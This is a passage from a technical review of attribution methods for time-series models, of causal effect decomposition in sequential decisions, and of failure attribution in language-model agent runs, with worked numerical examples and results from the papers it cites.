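Integrated gradients starts from a reference input, usually all zeros, and moves gradually to the actual one. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each reading:

score = (reading − reference value) × average sensitivity along the path.

The scores add up to the difference between the predictions at the two ends. On the readings 0, 1, 1, 0, the scores for the alarm monitor's state at minute 3 are 0.5 for minute 2 and 1 for minute 3, the same as the Shapley values.

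Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that older tests underrated this method because they masked all the top readings at once. Suppose masking reading A lowers a prediction by 0.3 and masking reading B raises it by 0.3. Masking both changes nothing, so a method that correctly picks A and B appears to have failed. A method that picks two readings that each lower the prediction by 0.1 when masked seems better, because together they lower it by 0.2.

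Jang and colleagues instead replace the readings one after another and add up the sizes of the changes in the prediction. They call this total the cumulative prediction difference. A and B then count for 0.6 and the two weaker readings for 0.2.

The TIMING paper also reports two problems with using integrated gradients on time series. The method scales every reading down together, so it never shows what happens when the pattern over time breaks. The scaling also produces unrealistic inputs. In ordinary units, a patient with a heart rate of 80 and a temperature of 37 °C would have a heart rate of 40 and a temperature of 18.5 °C halfway through. TIMING keeps random stretches of the series at their actual values while it scales the rest, and averages over many such choices, but its scores don't necessarily add up to the change in the prediction.

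On the MIMIC-III mortality task, with zeros as replacements, TIMING reached a cumulative difference of 0.366, compared with 0.342 for plain integrated gradients, 0.020 for WinIT and 0.015 for FIT. The gap between TIMING and integrated gradients is about the size of the standard error. It is smaller with average values as replacements, where TIMING scored 0.177 and integrated gradients 0.172. On the other five real datasets, with zeros as replacements, TIMING's gain ranged from 1% to more than 100%.

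The much larger gap between the gradient methods and WinIT is harder to interpret. The test replaces individual readings, and WinIT gives higher scores to readings whose information later ones may repeat. Replacing one such reading may barely change the prediction, as in the fever example.

### SWING: why did the prediction change?

A risk of 50% means one thing for a patient who was at 90% an hour ago and another for a patient who was at 10%. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, therefore explain the change between two predictions instead of the latest prediction alone. They treat the difference as the output of a single function:

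g = prediction from the later window − prediction from the earlier window.

Existing attribution methods can then explain g, and Kim and colleagues adapted 14 of them. *DeltaSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values for the same purpose in patient monitoring.

When a model uses a sliding window of recent data, its prediction can change because new readings enter the window, old ones leave it, or the remaining ones become one step older. A patient's predicted risk may therefore change even if the newest measurements are unremarkable.

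Kim and colleagues' method, SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), replaces the all-zero reference with the patient's recent past. It moves from one actual window to the next, so the inputs along the path stay close to real data. It averages the results from two starting points, the windows just before each of the two predictions, so the scores add up to the change between those predictions.

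The choice of reference can change the explanation completely. With the readings 0, 1, 1, 0, the alarm monitor's state fell from 1.5 at minute 3 to 0.75 at minute 4. The table shows the results of both kinds of integrated gradients for this fall, counting any readings before minute 1 as zero.

| Reading | Score with an all-zero reference | Score with SWING |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 1: 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minute 2: 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
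| Minute 3: 1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Minute 4: 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −0.75 | −0.75 |

With the all-zero reference, the explanation is that the state fell because the two high readings were fading. With SWING, it is that the state fell mainly because the newest reading was 0 when the recent ones had been 1. Both are correct, since the high readings counted for less at minute 4 and another high reading would have raised the state to 1.75. An operator who wants to know what just happened would probably prefer the SWING explanation.

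On a MIMIC-III task of predicting when patients would deteriorate, SWING had a cumulative prediction difference of 23.87 thousandths, ahead of WinIT at 19.64 and integrated gradients at 13.42. But WinIT beat SWING when the researchers combined each reading's scores across neighbouring time steps.

Kim and colleagues replaced removed readings with the last earlier value. In a separate check using SWING's scores, replacing them with zeros more than doubled the measured change, and the resulting inputs were much less plausible under a model of normal patient data. Part of a high score under zero replacement may therefore come from the network's response to implausible inputs.

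The ranking of WinIT and integrated gradients has reversed twice on data from the same hospital. Higher numbers are better in each row below, but they can't be compared across rows.

| Test | Integrated gradients | WinIT |
|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues: mask to the end of the series, measure the loss of accuracy | 0.020 | 0.099 |
| Jang and colleagues: replace single readings with zero, add up the changes | 0.342 | 0.020 |
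| Kim and colleagues: replace readings with the last earlier value, add up the changes in g | 13.42 | 19.64 |

The tests also used different networks or prediction tasks, so masking may not explain the whole reversal. Still, calling a method "the best attribution method on MIMIC-III" has no clear meaning without specifying the test.

SWING did worse than two other methods in a later test. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) used their own version of SWING to explain changes in a fault detector's score for a simulated data centre. They masked up to eight top-ranked readings and measured how much the change between successive scores shrank. On average, the change grew slightly with SWING, by 0.015. It shrank by 0.024 with integrated gradients using an all-zero reference, and by 0.026 with KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values.

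This test covered only 50 predictions from one trained detector. It also used zeros on a normalised scale as replacement values, which Kim and colleagues had avoided in their main tests. The result suggests that SWING's lead on patient data may not carry over to other systems, but it doesn't show that SWING is worse in general.

Rajkumar and colleagues were mainly interested in computation time. Computing a new SWING explanation at every step took about 63 milliseconds per decision on their hardware. Computing one only when the score or the inputs changed unusually, or when the last explanation had become too old, reduced the average to about 10 milliseconds. Between computations, the operator sees the previous explanation, labeled as such because it accounts for an earlier change, not the current one.

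### TempShap: one score for each forecast step

A forecasting model often predicts many steps ahead at once. Yesterday's air pressure might matter for the temperature an hour from now but not tomorrow, and a single score per reading would hide the difference. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) gives every input reading a separate Shapley value for each step of the forecast. For 24 hourly readings of 14 weather measurements and a 24-hour forecast, this makes 8,064 values.

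An earlier method, TimeSHAP (2021), used Shapley values to score measurements, time steps or individual readings in models that classify sequences. TempShap instead computes separate scores for each forecast step, based on the forecast's accuracy. The analyst replaces every reading with its average from the training data, then restores the readings one at a time and scores each by how much restoring it reduces the squared error. If restoring a reading brings the forecast from 3 degrees off to 1 degree off, its contribution in that order is 9 − 1 = 8. There are too many possible orders to try them all, so the analyst samples random ones and pairs each with its reverse.

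A positive score means that a reading made the forecast more accurate, and a negative score means that it made the forecast less accurate. TempShap therefore requires the true outcome. An engineer can use it afterwards to find which readings made a forecast less accurate, but it can't explain a forecast when the model makes it.

Shapley values handle repeated information differently from WinIT. In the fever example, they give each of the three high readings 0.2, with the prediction as the outcome and 37 °C as the replacement, because the readings are interchangeable and together account for the change of 0.6. WinIT gives all 0.6 to the first reading, and removing one reading at a time gives each of them 0.

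Zhao and colleagues tested this with two noisy copies of a signal that determined the outcome. When the copies were almost identical, removing one input at a time credited the pair with 50% of its joint value, while TempShap credited it with about 104%. When the copies had little in common, the results varied too much to distinguish the two methods.

TempShap was also tested on simulated data with signals planted at known times. One signal lay at positions 8 to 11 of a 24-step input and another at positions 16 to 19, so their centres were 9.5 and 17.5. TempShap placed the centres at 9.7 and 17.0.

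TempShap was tested on real data by deleting readings in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the forecasts got worse. The test used data on weather, the temperature of an electrical transformer, and exchange rates, with three kinds of network, each trained three times per dataset. TempShap's ranking beat one based on removing a single reading at a time in 26 of the 27 runs. Much of the advantage came from the signs of the scores, since a ranking by size alone, which treats harmful readings as if they were helpful, won only 16 runs.

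The advantage again depends on how deleted readings are replaced. The 26 wins came from replacing them with their training averages. When Zhao and colleagues instead used values inferred from the remaining readings, the advantage did not persist.

### When the known answer and the masking test disagree

Masking tests would be easier to trust if their results agreed with known answers. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using simulated series of 150 steps. Each series contained one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random place in background noise. In some tasks, the network had to tell weak patterns from strong ones, and in others, short patterns from long ones. The researchers then judged three attribution methods by whether high scores fell on the pattern and by whether masking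 high-scoring readings reduced the network's confidence.

The two judgements correlated only weakly and often differed on which class of series had the better explanations. In seven of the eight datasets, explanations were better for the stronger or longer pattern when measured against the pattern's known location.

Jang and colleagues found a similar conflict on simulated data. Two methods, Extrmask and ContraLSP, located the planted signals more completely than TIMING did, but masking the readings they selected changed the predictions less than masking those TIMING selected. They point out that the planted signals are not necessarily the right answer, because the network may not have learned to use them. For instance, a network trained to tell short waves from long ones could learn to look only for the extra length and treat everything else as short. Masking a short wave might then not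 change the prediction at all, even though the short wave is the planted signal.

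## Did an earlier event act directly or through what came after it?

An early reading can influence a later decision in two ways. The system may use the reading itself when it decides, or it may use something the reading changed, such as a stored state or a later reading. Attribution scores can mix the two, as WinIT did when it assigned all the credit to the first high temperature in the fever example.

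### Total, direct and mediated effects

The alarm monitor halves its state each minute and adds the new reading, so an old reading can affect a later decision only through the state. The table shows the results for the readings 0, 1, 1, 0 when an analyst sets the minute-2 reading and the minute-2 state separately.

| Minute-2 reading | State at minute 2 | State at minute 3 | Alarm at minute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
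| 1 (actual) | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 0, as follows from the reading | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1, held fixed | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0, held fixed | 1 | No |

The total effect of the minute-2 reading on the state at minute 3 is 0.5, the difference between the first two rows. Its direct effect, the difference that remains when the analyst holds the minute-2 state fixed, is zero. Its mediated effect, which passes through the minute-2 state, is the whole 0.5.

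Halpern's contingencies also hold later variables at their actual values, but they do so to stop a backup from hiding a cause. The analyst here blocks one route through which the cause acted, to see whether it also acted through another.

Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the analyst leaves out the earlier states and writes s(3) = 0.25 x(1) + 0.5 x(2) + x(3), the minute-2 reading's influence becomes direct. So a claim that an event acted directly is incomplete unless it lists the later events that its influence did not pass through.

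The monitor's state is a simple weighted sum, so direct and mediated effects always add up to the total. In general they don't. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only if given the drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. Pearl distinguishes several questions about this patient:

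- **Total effect.** Does giving the drug lead to recovery? Yes, because the patient then takes aspirin too.
- **Controlled direct effect.** Does the drug help if someone fixes the aspirin at a chosen level? It does with aspirin and doesn't without.
- **Natural direct effect.** Does the drug help if aspirin stays at the level the patient would have taken without the drug? No, because that level is zero.
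- **Natural indirect effect.** Without the drug, would the patient recover by taking as much aspirin as the drug would have prompted? No, because aspirin alone does nothing.

The natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the drug cures the patient. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which here means removing the drug. If a patient on both medicines stops taking only the drug, they go from recovering to not recovering, so the reverse direct effect is −1. The total effect is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1.

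The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 and called it the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Longer sequences can make this definition ambiguous. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes a case in which the natural direct effect has no definite value, because the direct effect could start before or after an intermediate event.

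### Three models and two readings

A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), tests whether attribution methods can tell direct influence from mediated influence. Its examples have only two readings, x1 and x2, and a model that uses them to forecast the next value. The second reading depends on the first:

x2 = d·x1 + noise.

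The plain model forecasts b·x2, and the two-reading model forecasts b·x2 + c·x1. Something that raises x1 in the outside world also raises x2, so it changes both forecasts. But only the two-reading model uses x1 directly, so a method that measures direct influence should give x1 a score of zero for the plain model and a positive score for the two-reading model.

The preprint then removes the noise, so that x2 is always exactly d·x1, and adds a discrepancy model:

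b·x2 + c·(x2 − d·x1).

The part in brackets is zero for every input that can occur, so this model always makes the same forecast as the plain one. The preprint therefore requires a score of zero for x1 in both models. As written, though, the formulas depend on x1 differently. The table shows the effect of raising x1 by 1, with b = 1 and c = d = 0.5.

| Model | Formula | Direct effect of x1 | Effect through x2 | Total |
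|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-reading | x2 + 0.5 x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Discrepancy | 1.5 x2 − 0.25 x1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The preprint reports these average scores for x1:

| Method | Plain (should be 0) | Two-reading (should be above 0) | Discrepancy (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
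| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The preprint concludes that standard methods confuse direct with mediated influence when nearby readings are correlated. Its scores support a narrower conclusion. KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods (saliency to SmoothGrad) correctly separate the plain model from the two-reading one and fail only on the discrepancy model. ShapTime clearly gives x1 undeserved credit under the plain model. The preprint also marks TS-MULE as failing on that model for a score of 0.01, but counts the same score from Dynamask as a success on the two-reading model.

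One of the preprint's theorems even states that SHAP gives x1 a nonzero score in a model like the plain one, whichever version of SHAP the analyst uses. KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 contradicts this. The explanation lies in how each version treats a reading it has left out. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two versions. Interventional SHAP fills in the missing reading without regard to the readings it has kept, while observational SHAP uses the kept readings to predict it. For a linear model, the interventional score is

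coefficient × (reading − average reading).

The plain model's coefficient for x1 is zero, so KernelSHAP's score for x1 is zero however strongly x1 and x2 are correlated. The discrepancy model's coefficient for x1 is half the size of the two-reading model's, and its KernelSHAP score is also half the size, to within rounding and sampling error.

The theorem does hold for observational SHAP. Suppose both readings average zero and x1 is 2. In the plain model with d = 0.5, knowing x1 alone raises the expected forecast from 0 to 1. If x2 is already known, x1 adds nothing. The Shapley value averages these two contributions, so x1 gets 0.5 even though the model never uses it.

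WinIT, FIT and Dynamask give x1 no undeserved credit, but WinIT and FIT also miss its real influence in the two-reading model, and Dynamask barely registers it. The preprint calls these methods the most promising because they replace removed readings with realistic values. That may be right, but a method that always returned zero would get the same scores as WinIT and FIT. WinIT's zero for the plain model is also surprising. Its formula should give x1 some credit there, because knowing x1 helps the generator predict x2.

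### Do inputs that never occur matter?

Whether the methods are wrong about the discrepancy model depends on the question. KernelSHAP is right to give x1 a score if the question is how the model's function responds when x1 changes and x2 stays the same, because the forecast would change. But if the question is what x1 contributes on inputs that can occur, the plain and discrepancy models are the same, and any difference in their scores reflects behaviour on inputs that cannot occur.

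Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional scores because they consider leaving out an input an intervention. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), other researchers took the opposite view for risk management because these scores test the model on combinations of inputs that never arise. Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the application and support this with two experiments.

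The first experiment used a model that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by interventional scores, since observational scores can give credit to features that the model ignores. In the second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. A rejected borrower needs to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist cares more about the genes than about any particular model.

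Someone checking a deployed system has good reasons to care about each kind of input. An engineer, for example, may need to know what happens when a sensor breaks, because the fault can produce an "impossible" input on which the models differ. If x1 is 1 and a faulty sensor reports x2 as 0 when it should be 0.5, the plain model forecasts 0 and the discrepancy model forecasts −0.25.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines credit and criminal-justice models that researchers built to discriminate by sex or race. The models discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones. SHAP and LIME therefore gave misleading explanations, and two measures that people use to check explanations also gave misleading results. An auditor who wants to know how such a model treats real applicants should ignore what it does with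 impossible ones.

Restricting the question to possible inputs creates a problem, however. Under the preprint's definition, a reading directly influences the forecast only if it still affects the forecast once all the other readings are known. Without noise, x2 also fails this test, because anyone who knows x1 already knows x2. Neither reading then counts as a direct influence on the plain model's forecast, although the formula is just b·x2. The functions b·x2 and b·d·x1 are identical on possible inputs, so no test limited to those inputs can show which reading the model uses.

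### One action in a long treatment

A forecasting model doesn't usually change the readings it will get next, but an agent's action changes the situation in which everyone acts afterwards. Researchers often describe such sequences as Markov decision processes. At each step the world is in some state, the agents choose actions based on that state, and the state and actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. To turn this into a structural causal model, an analyst adds a noise variable to each equation:

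action(t) = π(state(t), noise),
state(t+1) = f(state(t), action(t), noise).

Here π is an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The noise stands for everything random, so once its values are fixed, the equations determine the whole run. To ask what would have happened after a different action, the analyst works out which noise values fit the recorded run, changes the action, and recomputes everything that follows. Usually many noise values fit, so the answer is an average over them. The total counterfactual effect of the change is

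average outcome with the other action − actual outcome.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatments, and a clinician can override it. At step 10 of one run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 0.82 probability of succeeding.

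This figure doesn't show whether vasopressors would have helped the patient directly or by leading the clinician and the AI to choose better treatments later. The researchers separate these routes with a third run that could never happen in reality. In it, the patient gets ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have after vasopressors.

| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Probability of success |
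|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Mixed | Ventilation | As they would be after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Alternative | Vasopressors | As they would be after vasopressors | 0.82 |

Changing only the later actions raises the probability of success from 0 to 0.374, which is 45.6% of the total effect. Changing the treatment itself adds the other 0.446, or 54.4%, which passes through the patient's state.

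The percentages depend on the order of the two changes. The analyst could instead change the treatment first, keeping the later actions as recorded, and then change those actions. If vasopressors work only when the right treatments follow, as the drug in Pearl's example works only with aspirin, the method used here attributes the whole joint benefit to the patient's state. Changing the treatment first would attribute it to the later actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose formula adapts Pearl's theorem, acknowledge that the two effects don't simply add up when each is measured from the actual run. The 54.4% therefore comes from one reasonable way to divide the effect, and another could give a different number.

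A second experiment shows the division more clearly. Two simulated robots deliver coloured objects on a grid, following instructions from a language model. In the recorded run, both robots pick up pink objects. When the researchers changed one robot's choice to green, part of the effect on the total reward passed directly through the environment, because the penalties for crossing the grid depend on what a robot carries. When they instead changed the language model's instruction from pink to green, the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through later actions, because an instruction affects the environment only when a robot follows it.

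The analyst can divide the part of the effect that passes through later actions among the agents. To find the effect through the clinician alone, the analyst lets the clinician act as in the alternative run and keeps the AI's actions as recorded. The agents' separate effects usually don't add up to their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed sepsis runs, the discrepancy was as large as 95%. The researchers therefore use Shapley values, which always add up to the joint effect.

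In the step-10 case, the AI's later actions received a larger share than the clinician's later actions. The researchers suggest using such shares to assign blame, since a clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10, which excludes the 26.5% of the effect that passed through the AI's responses. Someone still has to judge what the clinician could have foreseen, because the calculation only supplies the percentages.

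### Why data can't settle what would have happened

All these figures, including the 0.82, depend on an assumption that cannot be tested with any data. Suppose that half the patients with a disease survive, with or without a drug. The drug might make no difference to anyone, or it might save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. A randomized trial would give the same result in both cases, but only in the second would a patient who died without the drug have lived with it.

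Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the same problem affects decision processes. In their example, an action leads to one of four states, with these probabilities:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

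One way to model the randomness is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and give each state a section of that range whose length equals its probability. Suppose the actual action led to state 2. If the sections are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, state 2 covers 0 to 0.25 and state 3 covers 0.25 to 0.5, so the same number would have led to state 3.

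If the sections are instead in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the number is still between 0.25 and 0.5, but under the alternative action that range belongs to state 4. If state 3 is recovery and state 4 is death, one model implies that the alternative would certainly have saved the patient, and the other implies that it would certainly have been fatal. Both models give the same probabilities for every action, so we can't tell from records or new experiments which is right.

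Dividing an effect into parts is even harder. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, prove that the effect passing through chosen agents generally can't be determined from data if the outcome comes more than one step after the action, even for averages over many runs and even with experimental data. The patient's state just after the action influences both the later treatments and the patient's later condition. In the mixed run, that state would have to have one value when it influences the treatments and another when it influences the patient's condition, which no experiment can arrange.

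### What the noise assumption costs

Both papers by Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity to get definite answers. This means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that, with everything else the same, a larger noise value never produces a value lower in that order. The noise variables must also be independent of one another. If these assumptions hold and the analyst knows the right order for every variable, the data determine the counterfactuals.

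Assuming noise monotonicity restricts only the model's counterfactuals. Any decision process has a noise-monotonic model that fits it, so a good fit to the data is no evidence for the assumption. To settle the counterfactuals, the order of the states must also be specified. Both models in the four-state example are noise-monotonic, each with its own order, and they disagree completely about what would have happened. Low, normal, high is a natural order for blood pressure, but it is much less clear how to order a list of treatments.

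In the 2023 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a simulation whose true causal model they knew, and found that some wrong orders caused large errors. Reversing the correct order did little harm, as one would expect, because it still pairs the same outcomes. In the four-state example, the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 both lead to state 3.

Triantafyllou and colleagues didn't know the true causal model for the sepsis simulation, so in their 2024 paper they repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of orders and reached similar conclusions. This supports the average shares over thousands of actions, but it is weaker evidence about the single case at step 10, where another order could change both the 0.82 and its division.

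Oberst and Sontag propose a different assumption, counterfactual stability. The outcome can change to another state only if the alternative action makes that state more likely relative to the one that occurred. In their example, the alternative action leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and makes state 3 less likely, so a switch from 2 to 3 would be odd, and stability rules it out. Stability alone doesn't give a single answer, so they choose a particular model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model, which many later researchers have also used.

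An analyst can also calculate the lowest and highest probabilities that any suitable model allows, without choosing one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that without further assumptions this range is often 0 to 1, and that wide ranges compound over many steps. In the four-state example, the range is 0 to 1 for each of states 2, 3 and 4.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, narrow the range with two assumptions. The first is stability, and the second is that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual run, or make a different outcome that could have occurred more likely. In the four-state example, stability rules out state 3 and the second assumption caps the probability of state 4 at 0.5, so the patient would have had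 at least a 0.5 probability of ending up in state 2 again. This contradicts both noise-monotonic models above, which lead to state 3 or state 4 with certainty, so assumptions that each sound reasonable can be incompatible.

Their method also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data. It searches for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have achieved a given average result under every model the data allow. In one simulated run, an agent on a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most counterfactual runs, but it would not have reached the goal in any of them. Changing two actions would have brought it to the goal in more than 60% of counterfactual runs. The number of actions identified as causing the failure therefore depends on what the investigator counts as success.

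The researchers compared this approach with one that uses only the Gumbel-max model. They used each approach to choose better actions for 100 recorded runs, then calculated the average reward in the worst case under the allowed causal models.

| Simulated task | All allowed models | Gumbel-max model only |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, less random | 283 | 227 |
| Grid, more random | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen lake | 34.6 | −4.80 |
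| Aircraft | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The results varied widely between runs, and a worst-case test favours a method designed for the worst case. But the Gumbel-max approach also often underestimated how many actions would have had to change. An investigator who relied on it could conclude that one different decision would have prevented a failure, when other models that fit the data equally well imply that it would not have.

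## Which step of a language-model agent's run caused its failure?

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly reads everything that has happened so far, chooses an action such as searching the web or running a command, and reads the result. A run can take dozens of steps, and when it fails, developers want to know which step to fix. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. In the most common approach, another language model, called a judge, reads the transcript and names a step. Developers can often restart an agent from the middle of its run, but this approach doesn't use restarts.

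### Judging from the transcript

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark Who&When in 2025 to test such judges. It contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with its decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieved a correct table of top films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the table with a second ranking and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answered that the rankings shared five films, but they shared six. The decisive error is labeled as step 16, although the failure became visible at step 19.

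The definition is counterfactual, but people assigned the labels by reading the transcripts and judging what a correction would have done. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at naming the exact step in the early tests was about 14%.

Scores have risen since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic without any special method. The models identified the labelled step in 43% to 52% of the benchmark's shorter runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of its longer runs, which average 29. The percentages for the longer runs imply that only 28 were tested, so each run accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

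Deng and colleagues have the judge first identify which earlier steps supplied the information used in each step. With the model GLM-5.2, this raised accuracy across all 184 runs from 17.9% with a plain prompt to 52.7%. Many of the plain prompt's wrong answers were close to the labeled step, since 68.5% of all its answers were within three steps of it.

A larger successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026), has 12,326 failed runs. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step and injects an error there, so the error's location is known in advance. On 300 of the text runs, GLM-5.2 identified the right step 69.7% of the time with a plain prompt and 80.3% with Deng and colleagues' method.

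However, injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain that the pipeline injects an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. For one agent, which plays text games, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the error in 310 of 311 runs. A simple classifier based on word frequencies also found the error in all 311 runs, using the wording of each step in isolation. GPT-4.1, given the whole transcripts, found it in 58.8%.

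Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the errors. Judges with no training on the benchmark's labels lost at most 9 points of accuracy, so they had not relied much on where the reasoning stopped. Judges trained on the labels had scored almost 100% before this change but then lost 31 to 99 points. High scores on injected errors may not carry over to natural ones either. On another benchmark, a word-frequency classifier found 66% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones.

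Some failed runs have no step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated airline and shop assistants whose task is to bring a database into the right final state. They searched each failed run for the first action that made that state unreachable, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In most of the other runs, the assistant gave up while it could still have succeeded. The convention is to label the point where it gave up, usually the end of the run. Always naming the last step therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs.

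Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a judge improves on the best rule of this kind. On the longer Who&When runs, the best score in the original study was 8.8%, while always naming the last step would have scored 12%.

### Redrawing a step

Shah proposes an experiment instead of a judge. To test a step, the investigator keeps the earlier steps as they were, restores everything the agent had seen by that point, has it choose the step again, and lets it continue to the end. Because the agent's choices are partly random, the investigator repeats this many times and measures how often the run still fails. The original run failed, so any success shows that the outcome was still undecided when the agent reached that step.

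Suppose an agent has to refund a customer for a late delivery. It looks up the order, opens a refund policy, checks whether the policy is current, pays the refund and emails the customer. It opens an outdated policy 20% of the time (the numbers here are invented). When it does, it fails to notice during its check 70% of the time, and otherwise it switches to the current policy. Nothing else is random. In the actual run, the agent opened the outdated policy, failed to notice and paid the wrong amount.

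| Step in the actual run | Chance of success if the agent redraws this step and continues | Chance lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 0.86 | 0 |
| 2. Opens the outdated policy | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 3. Misses the problem | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4. Pays the wrong amount | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Emails the customer | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows a problem with this measure. Looking up the order had nothing to do with the failure, but redrawing that step raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.86 because the agent also makes every later choice again, including which policy to open. In the previous section's terms, the 0.86 is a total effect, which includes the effects of those new random choices. Any harmless step before the real mistake will appear to matter for the same reason.

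Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference. Here that is step 3, where the agent missed the problem. After that, it was certain to pay the wrong amount, however many times the investigator redrew the later steps.

Under the benchmark's definition, the cause is instead step 2, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, because an agent with the current policy would have paid the right amount. Both steps are but-for causes of the failure. A developer might start with how the agent finds policies to make such failures less frequent, or improve the check as a safeguard. "The step that caused the failure" could mean either step, depending on which of these the developer wants to do.

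The last column of the table deals with the harmless first step in another way, by showing how much each step lowered the agent's chance of success. The lookup gets zero, opening the outdated policy gets 0.56, and missing the problem gets 0.30. These add up to 0.86, the agent's chance of success at the start.

The point of commitment can also change with the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of noticing the problem at step 4, just before it pays. Twenty reruns from there would probably all fail, so the rule would still select step 3. A thousand reruns would include about 20 successes, so the rule would select step 4 instead.

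A more serious limitation is that redrawing can't detect a mistake the agent always makes. If the agent opened the outdated policy every time and never noticed, redrawing any step would leave the chance of success at zero. The method would find no cause, even though giving the agent the right policy would have prevented the failure.

### Two steps that fail together

Some failures require more than one mistake. Suppose an agent leaks a confidential page only if it chooses the wrong recipient at one step and leaves the page in the attachment at another. Each time the agent resamples one of these steps, it has a 0.3 probability of making the mistake there, independently of the other step. In the actual run, it made both mistakes.

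| Steps held as they were in the actual run | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the wrong recipient | 0.3 |
| Only the wrong attachment | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.09 |

Redrawing either step while holding the other fixed lowers the chance of a leak from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91. Each single-step effect includes the benefit of breaking the combination, so adding them counts that benefit twice.

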